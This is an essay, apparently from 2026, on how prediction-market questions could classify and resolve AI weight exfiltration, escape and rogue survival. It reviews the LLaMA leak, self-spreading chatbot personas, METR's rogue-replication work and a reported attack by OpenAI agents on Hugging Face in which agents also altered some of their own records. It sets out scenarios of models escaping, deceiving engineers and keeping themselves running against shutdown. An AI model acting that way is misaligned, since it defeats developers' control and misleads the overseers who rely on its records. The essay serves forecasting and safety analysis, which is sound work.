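There is no known case of people hosting an escaped frontier model. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that AI systems had already broken out of their own systems and into others, but that full escape remained hypothetical. The evidence about hosts comes from people who spread weights leaked by a human, or who kept chatbot characters going.

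In early 2023, Meta was sharing its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers when someone posted it on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. 4chan users said they were running LLaMA on their own machines, and someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. One user's copy went offline after Meta asked GitHub to remove it, but CyberScoop reported that various torrents made the model easy to download.

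LLaMA could only continue text, and it had no part in its own release or spread. Its survival supports the view that being hosted shows little about a model's abilities, because people will preserve weights they find interesting or useful. It also shows why removing one host may achieve little. The largest version Vice mentions had 65 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would fit on a single 80 GB accelerator. A trillion-parameter model would have far fewer possible hosts.

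Some chatbot characters seem to have played a larger part in their own survival. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "personas" that appeared in conversations with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, and encouraged users to help them continue and spread. Users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved "spores", records that let a particular persona reappear later. Users often moved a persona to another company's model, and Lopez found that the AI frequently seemed to have suggested the move. She recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

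OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days, after attached users campaigned for its return. This resembles a restart after a shutdown, with the developer as the host. Lopez at first attributed the model's success to luck, but became less sure after studying the personas. A simpler explanation is that customers missed a product they liked and OpenAI wanted to keep those customers.

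Readers of the essay disagreed about who was responsible for the spread. One objected that a parasite's host is rarely willing, and that these users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid. Another argued that the impetus came from the humans, and that the chatbot amplified their half-formed ideas and sent them back. Lopez replied that a host's consent doesn't determine whether a persona behaves like a parasite, a word she reserves for personas that harm their users. Her approach is reasonable for studying how something spreads, but it doesn't answer the resolver's question, because a prompt that people like to copy will spread whether or not any AI is trying to spread it. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that the discussion had so far been fairly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites predicts.

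The personas also never took any weights. Each was a pattern of text that could run on a suitable model from any company. Its hosts saved a few pages of writing, which is a much smaller favour than paying for 13 accelerators. Lopez offered to archive personas for users who wanted to end an unhealthy relationship with one, and possibly to run them together if she got funding. Her essay is decent evidence that some people will act on behalf of an AI they care about, but weak evidence of how much they would spend or risk.

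METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" dealt with the danger more directly. As Air and colleagues describe it, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. By May 2026, Anthropic had removed replication from the capabilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and OpenAI no longer made releases depend on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the related risk of rogue deployments inside four AI companies, where the developer would be the unknowing host.

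A later paper, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), describes rogue replication as a population of agents that keeps running "without any principal's authorisation". It doesn't mention hosts, but if a volunteer host's approval counted as authorisation, one sympathiser could make a whole rogue population legitimate. It makes more sense to treat a host as a principal only if the model takes orders from him, not just because he pays its bills.

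### Judging escape and survival separately

A question writer can avoid some of this dispute by writing separate questions about escape and survival. The first would be whether a model caused its own exfiltration, and the second whether a copy is still running after, say, 90 days without depending on human direction. If a model gets out unaided and people who believe in it then shelter it, the escape question resolves Yes regardless of how their role is classified. The escape question resolves No if a thief steals the model, but the survival question can still resolve Yes if the model later supports itself.

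Asking about escape and survival separately also gives forecasters better evidence. Long survival may be due to a model's earnings, its admirers or slow police work, so it is weak evidence about the escape. A single question that requires both would resolve No if a model escaped and someone shut it down a week later, and readers could easily think nothing had escaped.

The survival question still has to specify how to treat human hosts, even if it borrows the test that Qu and colleagues use for persistence, which is whether new copies start faster than others remove them. Suppose the authorities remove four copies a week, volunteers start five, and the model rents a machine for one more. The population grows by two copies a week, but without the volunteers it would shrink by three. People who think that goodwill doesn't count would say that the model fails the test, because it starts only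 one copy for every four removed. If the model had recruited all five volunteers, people who see recruitment as a way of persisting would credit it with all six new copies.

### Waiting for a host to withdraw

Another remedy is to count survival as autonomous only if the model keeps running for a set time after a named host stops helping. For example, suppose a programmer who runs an escaped model at home deletes his copy on 1 March and closes the accounts he opened for it. The model passes if it is running somewhere else 60 days later because of something it did, such as renting a machine or persuading a new host. It fails if no copy is running, or if the only running copy is one that an admirer had saved and started without being asked.

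This is a fair compromise between the two views. Under it, a model can persist by recruiting people, but it can't pass just because people like it, so LLaMA would have failed no matter how many people downloaded it.

The 60-day waiting period should start when the last of the programmer's help runs out, including anything he has already paid for. Otherwise, if he had rented a server until the end of May, the model could pass the test without doing anything.

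A more serious difficulty is that the host may never withdraw. A host who doesn't know about the model will probably wipe the machine on finding it, which provides a natural test, but someone who hosts it out of conviction may continue for years. If the weights are shared by torrent, there is no single host to name. On a prediction market, a trader who also hosted the model could decide the outcome by switching it off or secretly paying for another server. The authorities won't want to run the test either, because they would try to shut down every copy at once rather than remove one host and wait two months.

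It is therefore better to add the withdrawal test as a condition on the survival question and keep a separate question about escape. If no host withdraws before the deadline, the resolver can record that the model survived with human help and leave open whether it could have survived without it. Forecasters would still have an answer about the escape.

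## Can investigators and question resolvers establish who did what?

A rule is only useful if somebody can find the fact it depends on, and the four rules depend on different facts.

| Rule | What the resolver needs to know | Where the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Last-choice | What a person knew when the copy left | Messages, approval records and the person's own account |
| Aim | Whose goal the copying served | The model's records, and reruns with one fact changed |
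| Control | Whether the model depends on people now | Wherever the copy is running |
| Separate-record | That a copy left, plus whatever roles someone can show | Network and storage logs |

The developer holds most of this evidence, but the evidence for the control rule is on someone else's machine, which investigators may never find.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful case for judging how quickly such facts emerge, because Hugging Face knew in detail what had happened before anyone knew who had done it.

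### From an unknown attacker to a named model

In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. It didn't know which model the agents ran on or who operated them. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an openly available model that had none.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Few victims of a break-in have such a full record, but a list of actions doesn't show who ordered them, or whether anyone did.

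OpenAI's technical report describes how the company linked its own models to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's own infrastructure. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

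The identification depended on matching two companies' records, and partly on luck. The activity that set off the alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate if the agents had stopped on 13 July. Hugging Face had the server address and might have worked out who was responsible alone. But if a criminal group had run an open model on its own machines, there would have been no cooperative second company with records to compare.

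Details kept changing after 21 July. OpenAI first mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, then said a week later that the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In reporting this, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had said none of the models involved were intended for public release, although GPT-5.6 Sol had come out that month. A resolver who relied on that story would have wrongly resolved a question about whether a publicly released model was involved. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported an earlier compromise of an internal service, which OpenAI believed it had fixed by 6 July. The full reports from OpenAI and METR followed on 26 August.

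Suppose the stolen files had included the weights of a private model. The table shows what a resolver could have concluded on each date.

| Rule | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-choice | Unknown | AI | AI |
| Aim | Unknown | AI, to get test answers | AI, mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Control | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of an independent copy, but no proof that there wasn't one |
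| Separate-record | Loss confirmed, and AI agents made the transfer | No person ordered it | The same, with much more detail |

A resolver who had to choose between "human" and "AI" on 16 July would probably have chosen "human", because Hugging Face had reported the incident to the police and had described an attacker who picked a model to use. That answer would have proved wrong within five days. By contrast, the verdicts under the last-choice and aim rules didn't change between 21 July and 26 August, even though the accepted explanation of the motive did. A question about whether the agents attacked mainly to get test answers would have resolved Yes on 21 July and, going by METR's findings, No on 26 August.

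Question writers can avoid the 16 July problem by setting two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. The full reports came 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, so an extra 90 days would have been more than enough in this case. It might not be enough for a theft by a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to share its records with the victim.

### What METR could check

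The best outside evidence on the agents' motives comes from METR, which acknowledges that its investigation was limited. OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. The two organisations also agreed to leave out how far the security breach had gone and how well OpenAI had investigated it. So a resolver can use METR's report to judge why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the report is little help in judging whether weights left OpenAI.

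OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says its report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This worry influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but METR stands by its findings.

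The evidence improved during the investigation. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it received 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the message board. If METR had stopped after two visits, it would have judged the whole group mostly by the agents found by searching for signs of the break-in.

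Most transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR says these analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a change an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies but can't rule them out.

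This bias matters to a resolver because a charitable reading makes it look as if an agent thought it had permission. Under either the last-choice rule or the aim rule, the resolver could then classify an event caused by an AI as an accident.

METR also estimates that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated (roughly 90 of 1,300). All the alterations it found were small and easy to spot. It found no case of an agent successfully changing its records after the fact, but it can't rule that out.

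These weaknesses matter more for some questions than for others. Slight unreliability in 7% of the records hardly affects a finding about why some 700 agents joined an attack. But whether one agent copied one set of weights might depend on a single transcript, which an agent that wanted to hide the copying would have had good reason to alter.

### What happened and what gets confirmed

Metaculus question 45467, *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, concerns whether the agents took OpenAI weights, a possibility that METR's investigation left out. The forecast stood at 7% among 14 forecasters on 9 September 2026. The title identifies the culprit, so resolvers don't have to choose between a human and an AI cause, but it doesn't specify whose confirmation counts. Confirmation from OpenAI would presumably be enough, while an anonymous employee's might not be.

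As with Manifold's question about disclosed cyberattacks, the forecast is the chance of an exfiltration that comes to light, not of any exfiltration. A forecaster who thinks there is a 28% chance that an exfiltration happened, and a one-in-four chance that it would come to light by the end of the year, could give 7% (0.28 × 0.25).

How much to infer from silence depends on who has been looking. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that weights left, and thinks that if they had, there was a 60% chance that someone would have reported it by now. Having heard nothing, she should lower her estimate to

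(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 2%.

If she thinks the chance of a report was only 10%, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine the extent of the breach, her estimate should barely move, to about 4.5%.

The essay *but have the weights left the server* proposes reversing the burden of proof. Its author doesn't think an escaped copy is likely, but wants OpenAI to demonstrate to independent experts that none exists, and wants developers to do the same after every breakout. The essay points out that other safety-critical industries have to produce detailed evidence that failures are extremely rare.

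Large weight files make it easier to show that no exfiltration occurred. The technical report mentions agents downloading a private file of 731 megabytes. A trillion-parameter model's terabyte of weights would be almost 1,400 times as large. A developer with trustworthy records of its outgoing traffic could show that nothing so large had left. It would be harder to rule out the loss of a much smaller model, or any loss if agents might have altered the traffic records.

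A developer also has to know where all its own copies are. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family by 23 July, then found one more version, with little traffic, on 29 July. A developer's first assurance that nothing is still running may only mean that staff haven't found the remaining copies.

A yes/no question with a deadline resolves No both when there is proof that no weights left and when there is no information at all. A question writer who wants to separate these cases could offer three answers: confirmed that weights left, confirmed that none did, and neither confirmed. If forecasters gave the third answer 80%, readers would know that a No on the yes/no version would probably reflect a lack of confirmation either way.

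### Who applies the criteria

Prediction platforms settle disputes differently. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, the US market Kalshi has a staff member with good judgement decide whether an event meets the criteria. This is quick, and someone paid to do it can be expected to read the evidence, which can be long. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists METR's report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. But one employee would have to decide whether a deceived engineer made a free choice, a question that divided English judges.

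Polymarket leaves disputed cases to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. They stake their UMA on an answer, and the losing side forfeits its stake to the winners, so each voter has a reason to predict what the others will say. The true answer is usually the obvious one to agree on, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the system works most of the time.

Resolving a question by vote works less well when people agree on the facts but disagree about what a word means. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He then wore jackets that some news organisations called suits and others didn't, and the voters switched sides several times before settling on No. The same could easily happen if a model persuaded an insider to copy its weights. Everyone might accept that the model lied and an engineer copied the files, but disagree about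 whether to call it an escape.

Voters trying to guess each other's answers will probably favour whatever word the headlines use, but headlines are a poor guide here. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, which has an AI-generated summary, describes both an "escape" and a malfunction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, rather than a model developing its own malicious goals. Neither "escape" nor "rogue" implies that any weights were exfiltrated, but someone who had read only the headlines might well think so.

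A vote can also be manipulated. Astral Codex Ten describes traders who wanted a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the US to resolve Yes. They waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then pushed for a new decision in their favour.

On Manifold, a question's author normally decides how it resolves, which is why one trader in the Clawdbot market saw the author's interpretation as the main risk. Authors know what they meant to ask, but few will have thought about split knowledge or false display screens in advance, and traders can't be sure how an author will handle a case the fine print doesn't mention.

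A fourth option is a "resolution council", a panel that would make a subjective judgement where no published source could settle the matter. Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list, rely on one. One question on the list is how likely it is that a model trained with far more computing power than GPT-4 would send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The compilers marked that question as possibly unresolvable.

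A council seems the best of these options for mixed cases. Its members could examine confidential evidence, publish their reasons and report a split vote. It would be slower and more expensive than the others, and many of the people best able to interpret an agent's records work for AI developers or depend on them for access. A council could decide what "informed" means, but it couldn't make up for missing facts. On 16 July, for example, it couldn't have established whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

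### How often raters agree on the cause

The choice of procedure would matter less if careful people usually gave the same answer after reading the same evidence. There seems to be no published figure for how often they agree on whether a person or an AI caused an incident. The closest figure comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot, but its agreement score combines cause with intent and timing.

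Several other projects have had people classify causes without measuring how well the classifiers agreed. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two researchers judged whether the nearest source of each harm was mainly human or technical, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sensibly marks records where the AI's causal role is debatable. But its second reviewer could see the first person's labels while checking all 487 records, so its compilers don't report an agreement score.

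Where researchers have measured agreement on related matters, they usually use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each label 90% of incidents "human" and 10% "AI". If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 82% of incidents (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which researchers usually call moderate.

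Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they are classifying. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted service failures into four technical causes, such as infrastructure and configuration. They tested their rulebook on a pilot sample and revised it, and when they relabelled 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, before discussing their answers the coders agreed only moderately on how the AI had failed.

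Deciding whether a model persuaded an engineer or only answered her questions looks more like the second task. Some disagreement would remain even with perfect instructions, because the reports are incomplete. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, based on more than 750 incidents, that uncertainty, including about causes, is unavoidable. Still, question writers could easily copy the engineers' habit of testing a rulebook before using it. They could give the fine print and a dozen invented cases to five people, then rewrite any clause those people interpret differently.

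### What the developer would rather call it

After an exfiltration, the developer will often be the first to know how it happened, and it has a stake in how the event is described. Calling it a theft makes the company a crime victim with poor security, but doesn't imply that its product is dangerous. An escape suggests that the model works against its owner and that every other copy might too. If the model persuaded an employee to take the weights, the developer could truthfully say that an employee stole them and leave out what the model had told her.

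A company can also have incentives to describe an incident as an escape rather than a theft. Reporting an escape advertises the model's capabilities, and may help a company that wants stricter rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's first statement described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The company later called the attack a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, and said that other developers' models would soon be as capable.

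OpenAI identified its own models within about a day of finding the evidence, but it was slower to explain its own part. The Record noted that the first statement didn't mention how long the agents had had access before anyone noticed. The warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed were fully reported only five weeks later, when Sabin (2026) covered the technical report in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Forlini found that the report still left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents, which a resolver would want to read first when deciding whether they had gone beyond their instructions.

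*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect the fullest data on their own systems but have little incentive to share some of what they learn. It suggests that regulators could require all developers to analyse the causes of incidents to the same standard.

The victim's account can sometimes serve as a check on the developer's. Hugging Face published its account of the breach before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI couldn't have changed the basic facts much. The two companies then worked together, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive on the value of solving AI safety collaboratively. If a developer loses its own weights, though, it is both the victim and the main witness, and there may be no outside account.

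A resolver should therefore give more weight to statements that go against the developer's interests. If the developer says its own model took the weights, that can usually settle the matter. If it blames a thief, the fine print could require support from a government, a court or outside investigators who have seen the records. Some real thefts would then stay unresolved for years, because companies and police often keep such evidence private. But without that requirement, a developer could get an AI escape classified as a human theft just by issuing a press release.

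## The same test cases under each rule, with draft question wording

The nine hypothetical cases below test every rule on the same facts. Each description includes who ends up running the model, because the control rule depends on that.

1. Employee leak. An angry employee posts the weights on a public site, and strangers download and run them.
2. Unaided escape. A model copies its weights to a machine it has rented and pays the rent from its own earnings.
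3. True argument. A model works to get a copy outside by showing an engineer management's real plan to delete it. She knows she has no permission, takes the weights home and runs the model there.
4. Deception. A model tells an engineer that the weight files are test logs. She sends them to an outside machine that the model has rented, and it keeps itself running there.
5. Directed agent. Thieves tell an AI agent which server to enter and which files to take, approve every step and run the stolen model themselves.
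6. Goal only. Thieves tell an agent to steal whatever is valuable. It picks out the weights overnight, and the thieves run the model.
7. Lawful task. An agent is sitting a test that allows only one method. It copies the weights of the model that scores the test to an outside machine so that it can practise on them, and the copy stops running when the test ends.
8. Willing host. A model escapes unaided and runs out of money. Sympathisers who know what it is pay for the only machines it runs on and let it choose its own tasks.
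9. Capture. A model escapes unaided. A month later fraudsters seize its accounts and its only copy, and it works for them.

Under the control rule, a model counts as autonomous in the table if it keeps itself running and nobody who knows about it can shut down every copy. The second condition alone would be a poor test because it would count the employee's leak as autonomous. No one can recall files that strangers have downloaded, but none of those copies runs until somebody starts it.

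| Case | Last-choice rule | Aim rule | Control rule | Separate-record rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee leak | Human: he knew and chose | Human: the grudge was his | Not autonomous: people start every copy | Loss: people in every role |
| Unaided escape | AI: no person approved it | AI: it served no person's goal | Autonomous: it pays its own way | Loss: AI in every role |
| True argument | Human: she knew and could refuse | AI: the model sought the copy | Not autonomous: she can switch it off | Loss: AI aim, person copied, person runs it |
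| Deception | AI: she didn't know what she sent | AI: the model sought the copy | Autonomous: it runs without people | Loss: AI aim, person copied, AI runs it |
| Directed agent | Human: thieves approved each step | Human: thieves wanted the weights | Not autonomous: thieves run it | Loss: people in every role, using an agent |
| Goal only | Human: the order to steal covers weights | Human: thieves would welcome them | Not autonomous: thieves run it | Loss: person's aim, AI copied, person runs it |
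| Lawful task | AI: no instruction covered it | AI: the instructions ruled it out | Not autonomous: the copy stops with the test | Loss: AI aim, AI copied, nothing running now |
| Willing host | AI: the hosts came later | AI: the model sought to leave | Not autonomous: the hosts can end it | Loss: AI aim, AI copied, person hosts it |
| Capture | AI: the fraudsters came later | AI: the model sought to leave | Not autonomous: fraudsters direct it | Loss: AI aim, AI copied, person now runs it |

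The lawful-task case resembles the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an account by the think tank IAPS, describes the AI as acting outside its developer's intentions. The last-choice and aim verdicts both depend on that fact.

### Where the rules disagree

If a question asks whether an AI escape will happen, "AI" and "autonomous" mean YES, and "human" and "not autonomous" mean NO. The last-choice, aim and control rules then give the same answer in five of the nine cases: the two clean ones, the deceived engineer and both thefts. The separate-record rule counts a loss in all nine and gives no verdict to compare.

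The last-choice and aim rules give different results only for the engineer who gave in to a true argument, because the model formed the aim but the decision to act was partly hers.

The control rule classifies the lawful task, the willing host and the capture differently from both of them. In all three, the weights left without any person's approval, and the classification changes because of the last step, keeping the model running. The control rule classifies the persuaded engineer's case the same way as the last-choice rule, but only by coincidence. If she had given the model its own machine and money and then lost the password, the control rule would probably have classified the case as autonomous, even though her choice to copy the weights would have been the same.

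Small changes to the rules would alter these counts. If the last-choice rule required someone to have thought specifically of weights, the goal-only theft would count as an AI event and become the fifth case on which the rules disagree. If the aim rule attributed every means to whoever set the task, the lawful-task case would count as human. If the control rule were applied after two weeks, the captured model would still be independent, and all three rules would classify the case the same way.

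The counts also don't show how often the rules would disagree in practice, since nobody knows how common each case will be. If most losses are ordinary thefts, the choice of rule will rarely matter to a resolver. It would still matter to forecasters, who have to estimate in advance how likely the rare cases are.

### What an undefined "autonomous" does to a forecast

Some questions don't make clear which rule applies. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers incidents in 2026 that cause more than $100 million in damage. An incident can qualify if an AI system operates in ways its developers didn't intend, but the market resolves NO if the damage comes from "misuse by humans rather than loss of control by the AI itself". A goal-only theft could fit both descriptions, because the thieves misused the agent and its developer didn't intend it to steal.

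The next table shows how much this can matter. All the numbers are invented. The table divides a 10% chance that a developer loses its weights into five kinds of event. In this example, the persuaded insider knows what she is copying, and accidents don't happen.

| Event | Invented chance | AI event under last-choice rule | AI event under aim rule | Autonomous under control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
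| People act alone | 5% | No | No | No |
| Persuaded insider | 1% | No | Yes | No |
| Human-started | 2% | No | No | No |
| Escape with human hosts | 1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI acts alone | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total counted** | **10%** | **2%** | **3%** | **1%** |

If a question asks about an "autonomous" loss without defining the word, the forecast is 1% on the narrowest reading, which covers only the last event, and 5% on the widest, which covers every event in which an AI played a major part.

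Suppose eleven forecasters accept every number in the table and differ only in how they read the word. If six read it narrowly and five widely, their median forecast is 1%. If one of the six then switches to the wide reading, the median becomes 5%. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site's community prediction is a median weighted toward recent forecasts, so a published forecast could jump like this even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

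Scoring doesn't correct the problem. A common score is the squared error, (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, and a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Error if YES | Error if NO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99² = 0.980 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.95² = 0.903 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |

Both forecasters score badly if the event happens, and the difference between their scores doesn't reflect who understood the risk better. If the resolver uses the wide reading and 5% is the right probability, the narrow reader's expected error is higher by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. That average difference is so small that a question writer could look at years of scores without noticing that half the forecasters had answered a different question.

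### Draft wording for each rule

The drafts below share one definition:

> A loss means that enough of a developer's unpublished model weights to run the model leave its systems without its permission.

The phrase "enough to run the model" follows the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, which defines weights partly by whether they would allow someone to reproduce or use the model. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* instead requires either the complete weights or a checkpoint (a saved copy) from at least 70% of the way through training. A percentage is more precise, but a thief might be able to run a model that was only 60% trained, and outsiders would rarely know how far training had progressed.

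Last-choice rule:

> This question resolves YES if an AI system knowingly causes a loss and no person freely gave an informed order or approval for the transfer. An order or approval is informed if the person knew what was leaving, where it was going and that the owner had not agreed. A general order to steal valuable files also counts as informed. Approval does not count if an AI system obtained it by lying about any of those facts or by threatening serious harm.

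Under this wording, the question still resolves NO if a model causes the loss by winning an engineer's affection. The resolution also depends on what the engineer knew at the time, and she may be the only witness.

Aim rule:

> This question resolves YES if a loss happens because an AI system acted to get a copy of the weights out, and no person had already planned the copy, ordered a theft that would cover it, or trained the system to escape. If the system took the weights to finish a task, the loss counts only if the person who set the task had ruled out that step or would clearly have refused it. A copy that leaves as a side effect, such as in a routine backup, does not count.

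The first sentence addresses two difficulties in existing markets. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* allows broad instructions such as "improve our security" but excludes direct ones such as "steal these secrets". An order to steal whatever is valuable directs the AI to steal without specifying the files, so traders could argue for either side. Under the draft, the order covers the weights, and the loss resolves NO.

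The clause on training follows Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident*, which excludes a model that a student deliberately trained to break out of sandboxes. Its author wants to know about harmful goals that arise spontaneously. Without such a clause, a question could resolve YES because a researcher trained a model to escape and it did.

The draft's weakness is that resolvers can't observe an aim directly. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the "clairvoyance test", which is whether someone who can see the future could settle the question. One of their examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The draft does a bit better because a clairvoyant could see who first took steps towards a copy. But "would plainly have refused" is about something that never happened,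 so even a clairvoyant might have to guess.

Control rule:

> This question resolves YES if, after a loss, at least one copy keeps itself running outside the owner's systems for 90 consecutive days. During that time, no person directs it, restarts it or knowingly pays for it, and no person who knows about it can shut down every copy. Who or what caused the loss does not matter.

This question could resolve YES if a thief deliberately released a model, but would resolve NO if a model escaped by itself and lasted 89 days. It may also be hard to prove that nobody could have shut the model down.

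Separate-record rule:

> This question resolves YES if a loss happens through theft, leak, accidental release or escape, whoever or whatever caused it. The resolver also publishes who formed the aim, who made the copy and who keeps it running, and enters "unknown" wherever the evidence is inconclusive.

Naming both theft and escape avoids an argument about whether a model can steal itself. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 used a similar list. According to National Law Review, it covered theft, inadvertent release and escape of weights under one heading. The weakness of this wording is that forecasters don't predict what the record will show about AI's role, so they would give the same 10% whether they thought AI was behind a tenth of the losses or nearly all of them.

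### A composite question

Asking a separate question about each of the most useful entries in the record fixes that. The Metaculus guidelines similarly suggest asking several specific questions instead of one grand one when a topic fails the clairvoyance test.

> Parent question: Will a developer on the attached list suffer a loss between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2027? Theft, leak, accidental release and escape all count.
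>
> Aim: Will there be such a loss in which an AI system acted to get the weights out before any person had planned or ordered it?
>
> Copy: Will there be such a loss in which an AI system chose the files and sent them out without a person directing each step?
>
> Survival: Will there be such a loss after which a copy keeps itself running for 90 consecutive days, while no person directs it, restarts it or knowingly pays for it, and no one who knows about it can shut down every copy?

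The same fine print would apply to all four:

> A statement by the developer, a government, a court or outside investigators who have seen the records is enough to confirm a loss. For each sub-question, the evidence must make the answer more likely than not. If the developer blames a person, one of the other sources must support that claim. All evidence must be public by December 31, 2028. If none of these sources has confirmed a loss by then, all four questions resolve NO. If one has, but the evidence does not establish one of the roles, only the sub-question about that role resolves Ambiguous.

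With the invented numbers, the parent question should be at 10%, the aim question at 3%, the copy question at 4% and the survival question at 1%. The 4% for copy consists of the human-started thefts, the escapes with hosts and the escapes by AI alone. The sub-questions overlap (an unaided escape that lasts 90 days would resolve all of them YES), so their forecasts don't have to add up to the parent's. Dividing 3% by 10% gives a 30% chance of an AI aim *if* weights get out.

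None of the sub-questions covers a model that only helped with someone else's plan. The House bill is broader, since it would require developers to report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights or "otherwise facilitate" their unauthorised transfer. A question writer could use that phrase in another sub-question, but the wording might then cover cases where a chatbot helped a thief write a convincing email.

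**Proof.** The draft requires evidence of what happened, but the developer doesn't have to call it an escape. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against questions that depend on someone using particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vaguer ones.

**The evidence date.** Manifold's loss-of-control market requires an incident to both happen and be publicly documented by December 31, 2026, so an incident in late December would have almost no chance of counting. The draft allows at least one more year for documentation. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers that sign it to update the authorities at least every four weeks until they resolve a serious incident, and to keep their documentation for at least five years, so the records should still exist when the resolver needs them. However, the records go to regulators rather than the public,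 and the House bill would also exempt its reports from disclosure.

The writer should also state plainly that late evidence doesn't count. According to the checklist, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise, so forecasters could reasonably expect a theft in 2027 to count even if it became known in 2031.

**The default.** Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain and annuls it if the facts are clear but one of the question's key assumptions turned out to be wrong. A confirmed loss with an unknown aim belongs in the first group. Forecasters get no score in either case, and that has a side effect. Suppose investigators can always establish the aim when a person formed it, but only half the time when an AI did. Half of the 3% for AI aims would then resolve Ambiguous. Of the remaining 98.5%, only 1.5 points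 would resolve YES, so a well-calibrated forecaster should enter

1.5 / 98.5 ≈ 1.5%,

which is half the real risk. Making unknown aims resolve NO would also give 1.5%. It would help more to add a question about whether there will be a confirmed loss whose aim remains unknown, because that forecast would show readers the missing 1.5 points.

The composite also takes a lot of work to resolve. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects questions that need more than about 15 minutes of its administrators' time unless they are important enough, and METR's 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack would take longer than that to read. Under the checklist, a question also shouldn't depend on a link to another question, so each sub-question should repeat the definition of a loss in full. That makes the page longer, but forecasters who open only the aim question will see the definition.

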